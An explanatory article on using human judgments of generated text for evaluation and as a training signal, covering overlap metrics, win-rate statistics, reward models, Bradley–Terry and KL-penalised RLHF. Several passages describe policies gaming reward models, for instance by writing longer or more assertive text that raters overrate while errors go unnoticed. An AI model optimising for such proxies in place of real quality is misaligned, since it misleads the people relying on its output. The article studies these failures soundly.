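# Human feedback on generated text as a measure and as a training loss

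## Two uses of human judgments on generated text

Human feedback on generated text consists of people's judgments of what a language model has written, such as a score for a translation, a choice between two summaries, or a mark under a wrong word. Developers use these judgments mainly to measure how good a model is and to train it, by turning the judgments into a training objective. Because training changes what the model writes, a flaw in the judgments that would only have made a measurement wrong can end up in the text itself.

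Both uses grew out of dissatisfaction with two older tools, the usual loss function for training language models and the automatic metrics for evaluating them.

### Cross-entropy and word overlap

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so as to reduce a quantity called the *loss*. The usual loss is next-token cross-entropy. For an input x and a human-written text with tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

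L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over all T tokens. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that the human writer in fact used. Minimising it amounts to maximising the likelihood of the human text, which is why many papers speak of maximum-likelihood training instead.

Suppose the human text reads "we're cycling to the beach", and the model gives the last word, "beach", a probability of one half. That position adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. The amount is the same whether the other half of the probability is on "seaside" or "airport", because the formula uses only the probability of the word in the human text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. One reason they gave for looking beyond likelihood was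 that the objective treats an invented fact and an unlucky choice among synonyms alike. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes the same criticism in terms of major and minor errors.

The complaint would be weaker with unlimited data and a large enough model, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities exactly match those of human writers. Real models don't match them exactly, and the loss doesn't show which errors to fix first. Even a perfect match would not be ideal because, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, likelihood pushes the model to give some probability to every human example, including the careless ones. The model also continues a person's text in training but its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead to contexts unlike any it has trained on.

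For grading, the field long relied on two metrics that compare a model's text with one or more human-written references. BLEU, which Papineni and others introduced for machine translation in 2002, measures precision: what share of the word sequences in the machine's output also occur in the references. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ)

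Here pₙ is the share of matching sequences of n words, corrected so that repeating a matching phrase adds nothing. The weights wₙ are usually equal, and BP is a penalty on outputs that are too short. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) is a family of related measures for summaries. They count the word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with human ones. They emphasize recall, the share of the human summary that also appears in the machine's.

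Overlap metrics have the same fault as cross-entropy, since they treat every mismatch as equal. Suppose the reference is "First date tomorrow, going to the beach". The summary "First date tomorrow, going to the airport" is false, yet it shares six of its seven words and five of its six word pairs with the reference. The summary "My first romantic outing is tomorrow, at the seaside" is true, but it shares only three of its nine words and no pairs.

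Automatic metrics such as BLEU are cheap and have some value. Papineni and others found that BLEU ranked five translation systems much as people did. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) collects later criticism, including a structured review by Reiter that found a low correlation between BLEU and human judgment. This is partly because a huge number of different translations can share one BLEU score, a point that *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* takes from work published in 2006.

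### From a measure to a loss

In their 2022 Hugging Face blog tutorial, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla start from these shortcomings. They observe that what makes a text good depends on its purpose. A story should be inventive, an informative passage true, and a piece of code executable. Writing a formula to capture all these qualities seems hopeless to them, so they ask whether people's feedback could serve as the measure of performance and, going further, as the training loss.

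Human judgments are hard to use directly as a training loss. A computer can calculate how cross-entropy would change if a given parameter were slightly larger, but a person who prefers one of two summaries cannot say how that preference depends on any given parameter. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training by trial and reward, avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each text that the model produces. It needs a great many scores, and people are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model on a stock of human judgments and let it do the scoring. The tutorial's name for the whole procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has lasted, and so has its framing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

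Four terms describe this arrangement. The *policy* is the text-generating model that developers are training or evaluating. The *reference model* is the policy before training on human judgments. Developers keep a frozen copy of it to measure how far the policy has drifted. The *reward model* is the second model, which predicts how much people would like a text and gives the prediction as a single score. A *proxy score* is any score that developers optimise in place of the quality people want. The usual example is the output of a reward model, but a BLEU score is also a proxy score when developers train a translation system to raise it. Maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative, so "loss" and "reward" differ only in sign here.

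### The forms a judgment takes

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, describes a judgment as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns feedback. The feedback may be a number, an order of preference, a list of errors, a correction or a sentence of advice, and its form affects how it can be used. One of the survey's examples is a bad translation of a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese. The English output has "worst" instead of "best" and "are" instead of "is".

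A *rating* turns this into a number, 0.7 in the survey's example. Ratings are easy to average, but the 0.7 doesn't show that the translation inverted the meaning. A stricter person might have given the same sentence 0.3 for the same reasons. Hugging Face's tutorial warns that such differences between people make raw scores noisy and poorly calibrated, and recommends rankings for training a reward model.

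*Error marking* records the location, type and severity of each error, which the rating omits. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a standard scheme for translation, a professional translator marks "worst" as a major error of accuracy and "are" as a minor error of fluency. Cross-entropy does not make this distinction. Error marking takes professional time, however, and in 2023 Fernandes and colleagues still listed such marks among the kinds of feedback that developers had not fully used to improve models.

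In a *pairwise comparison*, a rater only picks the better of two texts. Raters need no common scale, and according to the survey, people find rankings easier to give than scores, which helps when training needs more judgments than an evaluation would. But a comparison alone doesn't record how much better the chosen text is, or why. Choosing a summary with one invented fact over a summary with three produces the same record as choosing between two excellent summaries.

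People also contradict one another, whatever form their feedback takes. Fernandes and colleagues concede that a single feedback function cannot represent raters who disagree about the same text.

### Reporting, selecting and training

The survey's preprint, *Bridging the Gap* (2023), lists assessing a model's performance as one purpose of feedback. It also distinguishes feedback that changes a model's parameters from feedback that steers generation while the parameters stay fixed. This leaves room for a third use between measurement and training, in which judgments determine which text a reader receives, or which version of a model a company releases, without training anything. Reporting a model's performance puts the least pressure on the judgments, selection puts more, and training puts the most.

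One of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues print can serve as an example for all three. A young man has his first ever date the next day, cycling to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he wants tips on what to bring and do. Summary A says that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. Summary B says that his first ever date is tomorrow, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited; it asks for tips and ends with "Thanks!". Both summaries are real model outputs. Suppose that a rater prefers B.

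In *reporting*, the preference adds one to a count. In an evaluation with a hundred such comparisons, it raises the *win rate* of the system behind B, the share of comparisons in which people prefer its text, by one percentage point. If the rater chose badly, the reported win rate is one point too high, but the system's behavior doesn't change.

In *selecting*, the preference determines which text the reader gets. When there are many candidates, a reward model usually stands in for the rater. In this procedure, known as best-of-n, the policy generates n texts and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Preferences can also be used to choose between versions of a model, in which case many comparisons together determine which version is released. A bad judgment gives a reader the worse text or helps the weaker version win. However, selecting only chooses among texts that existing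 models would have written anyway.

In *training*, the comparison becomes an example from which the reward model learns to score B above A. The policy is then trained to write texts that score higher, on this post and on every other. But B differs from A in several ways. It mentions that the date is the young man's first, which is surely the main point of the post. It is also three words longer, reports his feelings, and includes "Thanks!", which tells a reader nothing. We can't tell from one comparison which of these differences the rater liked. Thousands of comparisons narrow down the possibilities, but if raters tend to favour longer summaries, or if the better summaries in the sample happen to be longer, the reward model can learn to reward length. The policy may then write longer summaries of posts on other subjects, which the rater never read.

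### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the danger: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities, although Fernandes and colleagues, like many others, credit it to Goodhart.

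As a slogan, Goodhart's law does not explain why the measure should fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms, three of which bear on generated text. The simplest arises because any imperfect score is part quality and part error. Choosing the texts with the highest scores therefore favors both good texts and texts whose scores were raised by error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable. The chosen texts can still be good, but their scores will be too high.

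When human judgments are only reported, selection does not inflate the scores, because nobody has used them to pick the texts. Random rater errors largely cancel over many comparisons. A shared bias, such as a preference for longer texts, does not cancel, but nothing makes it grow either. Picking texts by their scores inflates those scores, and picking from more candidates inflates them more. The same is true of model versions. If a company compares twenty versions and publishes the best one's win rate from the same judgments that picked it, that number is probably too high, even if the company calls the exercise an evaluation.

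The other two mechanisms can also affect training. In the first, optimisation moves the policy away from the kind of text that people judged and towards text for which the link between score and quality may not hold. In the second, the reward model mistakes a correlate of quality for a cause, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy trained to score well can then produce long answers without the information. Someone who only uses the scores to report on ordinary answers may never notice the confusion, because the longer ones do tend to be better.

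The saying overstates the case by implying that making any measure a target must spoil it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical treatment, defines one outcome in which the proxy stays informative under optimisation and true quality rises to its maximum, and another in which true quality falls to its minimum. It is hard to tell beforehand which of these a given reward model will produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, explains part of the difficulty. A proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation, and the failure appears only once optimisation is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases. A reward model that agrees with raters about the reference model's summaries has passed a test on familiar cases, but training will require it to score summaries that the reference model would almost never have written.

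## Measuring a text generator with human judgments

Two careful evaluators can get different win rates for the same pair of systems, partly by chance and partly because of decisions they make before a rater reads anything.

### Setting up the comparison

An evaluator first decides what to ask raters. "Which summary is better?" lets each rater decide what makes a summary good, while "Which summary gets more of the facts right?" sets the criterion. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, rated texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same texts for a list of errors before giving an overall score. For almost every type of error, the second group's scores followed the errors more closely, so the checking had changed what they meant by quality.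 The model with the highest average also changed, from Falcon 40B without the checklist to MPT 30B with it, though the margins were small enough to be chance. An evaluator who wants both an overall score and a list of errors should get them from different people.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The result applies only to that population, so a company that wants a model for answering customers' emails should use a sample of those emails as prompts. Both systems should answer the same prompts, at the settings that users will get. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Miller warns against lowering it just to make the scores steadier, because that changes the behavior under study.

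Raters shouldn't know which system wrote which text. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with one of six models, the strongest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first read a page that described the model accurately, as a stronger one, or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read the stronger description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read the weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, although the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5 with some human checks, depended only on which model people actually used. These were impressions of a model over a whole session, and a description may have less influence on judgments of a single text, but hiding the names takes little effort. A rater who has used both systems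 may still recognise one by its habits, such as its use of bullet points.

The order of the two texts should also be random, in case raters favor the one they read first. The effect can be tiny. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent found that the model in first position won 49.94% of about 137,000 decisive votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Evaluators can show a judge model (a language model that evaluates text in place of a person) each pair in both orders. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth counted a judge model's preference only if it was the same in both orders. A person would remember the pair, so random order is the practical choice for human raters.

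Comparisons suit a choice between two systems, particularly close ones, because single scores may not distinguish outputs of similar quality, as Fernandes and colleagues point out. Ratings require fewer judgments when there are many systems, since comparing ten systems with each other involves 45 pairs. Hosking and colleagues combined the two methods by showing raters two outputs side by side and asking for a score for each, because earlier research had found that raters agree most when they see several outputs and score them all.

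With comparisons, the evaluator must also decide how to count ties. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons raters prefer system A 330 times and system B 270 times, and see no difference 400 times. A's win rate is 55% without the ties and 53% if each tie counts as half a win. A reader who sees only the 55% won't learn that raters saw no difference in 40% of the comparisons.

Finally, several people should judge some of the same texts, so that the evaluator can see how far they agree. Raw agreement misleads when one answer dominates: two people who each mark errors in 5% of texts at random will agree on about 90% of the texts. Agreement coefficients therefore subtract what chance would produce,

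(p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_a is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate p_e. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which for yes-or-no marks takes p_e = 2q(1 − q), with q the average share of "yes". At q = 5% that makes p_e about 0.1, so AC1 stays high for rare errors, where the older Cohen's kappa can fall close to zero. Over 200 pairs of outputs with repeated judgments, AC1 ran from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Anyone can see a refusal, while a false statement takes some research. But agreement only means that other raters would probably give the same answer, and they would do that too if they all made the same mistake.

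### How many comparisons

Suppose that n people each compare the two systems on a different prompt, and that A's observed win rate is p. The standard error, roughly the distance by which chance typically moves the observed rate away from the true one, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about √(0.25/n), where n is the number of comparisons. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate will contain the true rate in about 95% of such evaluations. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is five percentage points. A measured win rate of 55% then has an interval from about 45% to 65%, which includes 50%, so the evaluator can't say which system people prefer. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

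It is better to do this sum before paying anyone, a step that Miller recommends under its statistical name, power analysis. Testing at the 5% level means declaring a winner only if the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have an 80% chance (the "power") of passing that mark, the true rate must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. If the true rate is 55%, the five points between it and 50% must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

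0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.25/n), so n = 0.25 × (2.8/0.05)² = 784

That is about 780 comparisons. A true rate of 60% needs only about 200, and 52% needs about 4,900.

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, warns that with fewer than a few hundred data points, these intervals usually understate the uncertainty badly. For example, if a system wins twenty out of twenty comparisons, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%, while an exact binomial interval runs from 83% to 100%.

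The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but repeated judgments on one prompt are not. If system A misunderstood the prompt, all eight people who read its answer will tend to prefer B. They're right, but the evaluator has learned about only one failure. Miller's formulas for repeated answers to one question also apply here. The variance of the result comes partly from which prompts were sampled and partly from chance in individual judgments, and extra judgments per prompt reduce only the second part. If the probability of a rater preferring A varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, collecting K judgments per prompt instead of one multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3, which never falls below a third.

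If an evaluator collects judgments from eight raters on each of 100 prompts and treats all 800 as independent, the reported standard error will be 1.8 points. The correct figure is 3.2, the same as from 240 independent comparisons, and adding raters per prompt could not bring it below 2.9. One judgment on each of 800 different prompts would give a true standard error of 1.8.

When there are several judgments per prompt, *clustered* standard errors account for them by adding in the covariance between related judgments. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the naive one. Anthropic, the AI company where Miller did this work, advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, which here is the prompt. Raters can also form clusters, since one person's taste affects all their judgments. Hosking and colleagues let people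 take part up to 200 times. The Compar:IA data have no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not test how far the votes depend on a few very active visitors.

If the judgments are ratings, the evaluator should subtract one system's score from the other's on each prompt before averaging. Hard prompts lower both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. In one of Miller's examples, where the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the subtraction cuts the variance by a third.

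### What an overall score captures

A win rate, however precise, measures only what people preferred. To find out what influences these preferences, Hosking and colleagues began with ten errors that a response to almost any request should avoid. A response might be harmful, contain grammar or spelling mistakes, go beyond what a chatbot can do, repeat itself, refuse a reasonable request, ignore the required format, go off topic, state something false, misrepresent the request, or contradict itself.

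The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models or by people. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error, and a separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. A lasso regression, which sets negligible weights to zero, then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. Harmful text was among the four types with zero weight, but these were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that raters are indifferent to it.

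The weight on factuality may be small partly because the marks are noisy. Raters agreed least about factual errors, and unreliable marks pull a regression weight towards zero even when the errors themselves matter to people. Such noise would still be a problem for anyone relying on the marks.

Raters also had trouble judging each criterion separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no less true than the others. Raters correctly scored them below the response next to them more than 97% of the time, but were also more likely to mark them as false and self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then find errors to match it.

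The second experiment used 1,500 new texts to test whether a confident tone hides errors, as it might if impressions drive error marks. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, or did not specify a tone. Crowdworkers marked errors as before. Because a change of tone might change the number of real errors, the researchers also checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each group found a problem, excluding refusals.

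| Tone | False statement: crowd | False statement: authors | Misrepresented request: crowd | Misrepresented request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Unchanged | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Of these three tones, the assertive one had the most false statements by the authors' count and the fewest by the crowd's. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Their sample was also small, with 300 texts spread over five tones, or about 60 each. At that size, a rate of 20% has a standard error of five points, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The sixteen-point difference between the crowd and the authors on texts of unchanged tone is harder to explain away.

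Haste probably contributed to this. Workers were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the fee for checking a pair of texts was £0.60 and median pay came to just over £13 an hour. This suggests that a typical worker spent under three minutes checking two texts against the whole list of errors.

Texts rated more assertive also got higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did texts rated more complex (0.53). These correlations don't settle which causes which, because a good answer may simply sound more assured. To get a first look at what training on such scores might do, Hosking and colleagues compared models. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. They call this evidence preliminary.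 It is thin, because the companies built the two models differently in many ways, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though by another method.

### Do the findings hold for current models?

The study's models date from 2023, and raters now read much better text, but the general finding that form sways people's judgments has held up. On Compar:IA, which includes GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers with more bold text won more often, even after Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for which model wrote them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also supports the study's finding about the weight on refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues used a neural network to find the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in seven datasets. On LMArena, a public voting site, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage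 points lower, and Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold with one 19 points higher.

Raters' response to assertiveness seems to vary more across datasets. In one of the seven, HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, and on Reddit a definitive answer gained 8. But in PRISM, whose conversations often concern contested values, raters marked models down by 8 points for asserting definite opinions. This may be because people like confident answers to practical questions but dislike them on political ones.

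Current evidence is weakest on factuality. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and Zilinskas and colleagues did not check facts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) states that preference-based evaluation rewards perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrains factual correctness, but it takes this claim from earlier studies. None of these works repeats the comparison between crowd and expert error marks with a 2026 model. Newer models may well make fewer factual errors, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, and a rater with three minutes is no better able to check them than in 2023. An evaluator should assume that the problem persists but should not apply the 2023 percentages to newer models.

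### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair of texts for overall scores and £0.60 for marking errors. At those rates, the fees for 780 pairs are about £230 for overall scores and £470 for error marks. Separate scores can keep much of the information in an overall preference. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that a simple linear model, given only scores on fine-grained criteria, predicted people's preferences about as well as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout did. But the scores still aren't independent of one another, as the irrelevant responses showed, and anyone choosing one system must still decide how to weigh criteria such as fluency and accuracy.

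Expert raters address the missed errors more directly. Hosking and colleagues suggest a curated pool of trained and incentivised annotators. But if an expert judgment costs five times as much as a crowd judgment, the same budget buys a fifth as many, and the standard error grows by a factor of 2.2. Experts also have their own tastes and hypotheses. One compromise is to have the crowd judge everything and experts check a random sample, which at least shows how much the crowd misses.

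Length and style control leaves the judgments alone and adjusts the result. The evaluator fits a statistical model in which the probability that A beats B depends on the two systems and on how their answers differ in form:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ_f γ_f Δ_f)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and each β is a system's strength. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as length, in standard deviations, and γ_f measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The adjusted comparison uses only the β terms, as if the answers had been alike in form. In the Compar:IA data, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8.3%. If A has a raw win rate of 55%, or odds of 1.22 to 1, and its answers exceed B's by one standard deviation in both length and bold text, dividing 1.22 by 1.11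 and 1.083 gives adjusted odds of about 1.02, or a win rate of 50.4%.

A may not have deserved to lose that lead, because a longer answer may be more complete and a well-formatted one easier to use. In that case, the adjustment removes quality along with bias. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell the two apart. Their raw ranking of models had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The correlation fell to 0.703 after they controlled for formatting, a drop that could be chance, and to 0.635 after they also controlled for length and language. If the controls had mostly removed bias, the correlation would probably have risen. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and say that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could separate bias from quality.

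The size of the adjustment also depends on which other features are in the model. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds when it was the only feature, 19% alongside other formatting, and 11% once length and language were included, because long answers tend to have more formatting of every kind. The method can only adjust for features that have been measured. Compar:IA did not include assertiveness, so if visitors there believed a false statement because it was worded confidently, their votes still count in full.

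## Turning human judgments into a training loss

A person's rating has no gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Replacing the rater with a computer program would not be enough to provide one, because the policy picks its words at random. A small change to a parameter shifts the words' probabilities smoothly, but the text either stays the same or changes abruptly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason developers usually use reinforcement learning.

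People also can't rate texts as fast as models generate them in training. The summarisation models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) generated 2 million texts during training, in batches of 512. If people had rated every batch before the next update, at an hour per batch, training would have taken more than five months. At 15 pence a text, half of what Hosking and colleagues paid for overall scores on a pair, the ratings would have cost £300,000. The researchers instead used at most 60,000 human labels.

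The four main ways around these obstacles differ in the approximations they make between the rater's judgment and the text a reader gets.

### Learning from ratings directly

Let r(y) be the rating that a person would give to text y. The average rating of the policy's texts for an input x is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(y)

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ writes y. The ratings in this sum are fixed numbers. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and a computer can differentiate those. Because ∇π equals π∇log π, the gradient is

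∇J(θ) = E[r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

where E is an average over texts that the policy writes. In practice the policy writes a few texts, people rate them, and the program raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its rating. This is the usual cross-entropy update, applied to the model's own text and weighted by the rating. The method, known as REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

If all ratings lie between 0 and 1, training raises the probability of bad texts too, only less strongly. Developers therefore subtract a running average of the ratings from each rating. When two translations score 0.9 and 0.3 and the average is 0.6, the first gets a weight of +0.3 and the second −0.3. The subtraction makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value.

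This method's only approximation comes from chance in which texts the policy writes. It can also work with a rating for just one text per input, which is called *bandit feedback*, after the one-armed bandit, because nobody finds out how a different text would have been rated. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) improved translation systems this way even when the ratings were coarse, noisy and skewed, though the ratings came from a program rather than from people.

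Real ratings were harder to use. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings from eBay customers for the Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05), and the annotators hardly agreed with one another either. The customers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the seller rather than the translation. Training on the star ratings did not significantly improve BLEU, but training on customers' searches did. If someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the translation for containing the words of the search.

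The customers had rated an older system's translations, so the new system learned from a fixed log of those ratings. Collecting fresh ratings during training would have meant showing customers the output of an untested system, which companies prefer to avoid. Kreutzer and colleagues were surprised by how hard it was to beat the simplest use of such a log, which is to keep the translations with good feedback and train on them with cross-entropy, as if a person had written them.

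### Training a reward model

A better-controlled experiment the same year shows what a reward model adds. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked university students to judge 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks. One group rated the translations from 1 to 5, and another compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers then trained a translation system either directly on the logged ratings or on the scores of a reward model. They repeated the experiment with simulated judgments, which a program made by comparing each translation with a human translation. The system's BLEU score before this training was 27.0.

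| What the system learned from | BLEU, human judgments | BLEU, simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 800 translations, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| A direct rating for every new translation | not possible | 32.5 |

Direct learning gained the same half point from human ratings as from perfectly consistent simulated ones, so the small number of ratings limited it rather than the students' inconsistency. The reward model helped by scoring as many new translations as training required, but its gain came from more than the 800 ratings. To keep the model from memorising so small a set, the researchers drew about four in five of its training batches from 90,000 other translations, which they had scored against human references. The last row exaggerates what unlimited feedback could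 do, because the simulated rating there was closely related to BLEU.

Ratings did better than comparisons here, although Hugging Face's tutorial recommends rankings. The researchers had first standardised each student's ratings to remove differences in strictness. There were also fewer comparisons than ratings, since 800 translations make only 400 pairs. Most later work has still used comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

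A reward model that learns from ratings can simply minimise the squared difference between its score and the person's. Comparisons contain no score to match, so developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers text y₁ to text y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

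where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Taking the logarithm of that probability and reversing its sign gives a loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other summary, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The less probable choice also produces a larger correction, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in scores has a magnitude of 0.69, compared with 0.31 for the more probable choice.

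This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave it unchanged. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. They built the reward model from a language model they had already trained to summarise, adding a final layer that outputs a single number. The network is differentiable, so the gradient reaches all of its parameters.

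The Bradley–Terry formula puts every text on one scale and treats disagreement between raters as random. If half of the raters want short summaries and the other half want long ones, the best-fitting scores for a short and a long summary are equal. The reward model's scores would also be equal if nobody could tell the two summaries apart.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* needed only 5,000 judgments, each a choice of the best of four continuations, to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the cheerful model to the original 88% of the time, and using 20,000 judgments made almost no difference. For summarisation, the same paper used 60,000 judgments, and Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of almost 65,000.

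### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

With a reward model in place, the policy can write a text, get a score and update its parameters millions of times without a person. If the score were the only goal, however, the policy could drift towards strange texts that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model behind. The policy is trained to maximise the average of

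R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the texts that it writes. The first term is the reward model's score. The logarithm compares how likely the current policy and the reference model are to write this text, and β sets how much that difference counts. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to write a certain summary, the logarithm is 3.0. With β = 0.1, a summary that scores 1.2 then earns 0.9. A text that has become less likely than before gets a small bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's own texts, the logarithm is the *KL divergence* of the policy from the reference model, in nats. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

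Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from repeatedly writing one high-scoring kind of text, and it keeps the texts close to those the reward model was trained on. In the story experiments, raters judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β that differed only in their random seed ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments the researchers adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. The formula does not predict how β affects the quality that people actually want, so that effect has to be measured in experiments.

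The usual algorithm for maximising R is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a descendant of REINFORCE that limits how much the policy can change in one update. It replaces the running average with a value model, which estimates at every token how much reward the whole text will earn. PPO takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run four models (the policy, the reward model, the value model and the frozen reference model) and generate new text throughout training. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the first three were all the same size.

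New human judgments can be added during training. In the main summarisation runs of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people kept judging texts from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on judgments of the original model's texts. For the style tasks, the new judgments made no difference. Collecting judgments while the policy trains is awkward, because training must pause whenever the raters fall behind. Stiennon and colleagues instead alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the comparisons collected so far.

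The objective has an exact solution, which shows what training is aiming at. For an input x, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

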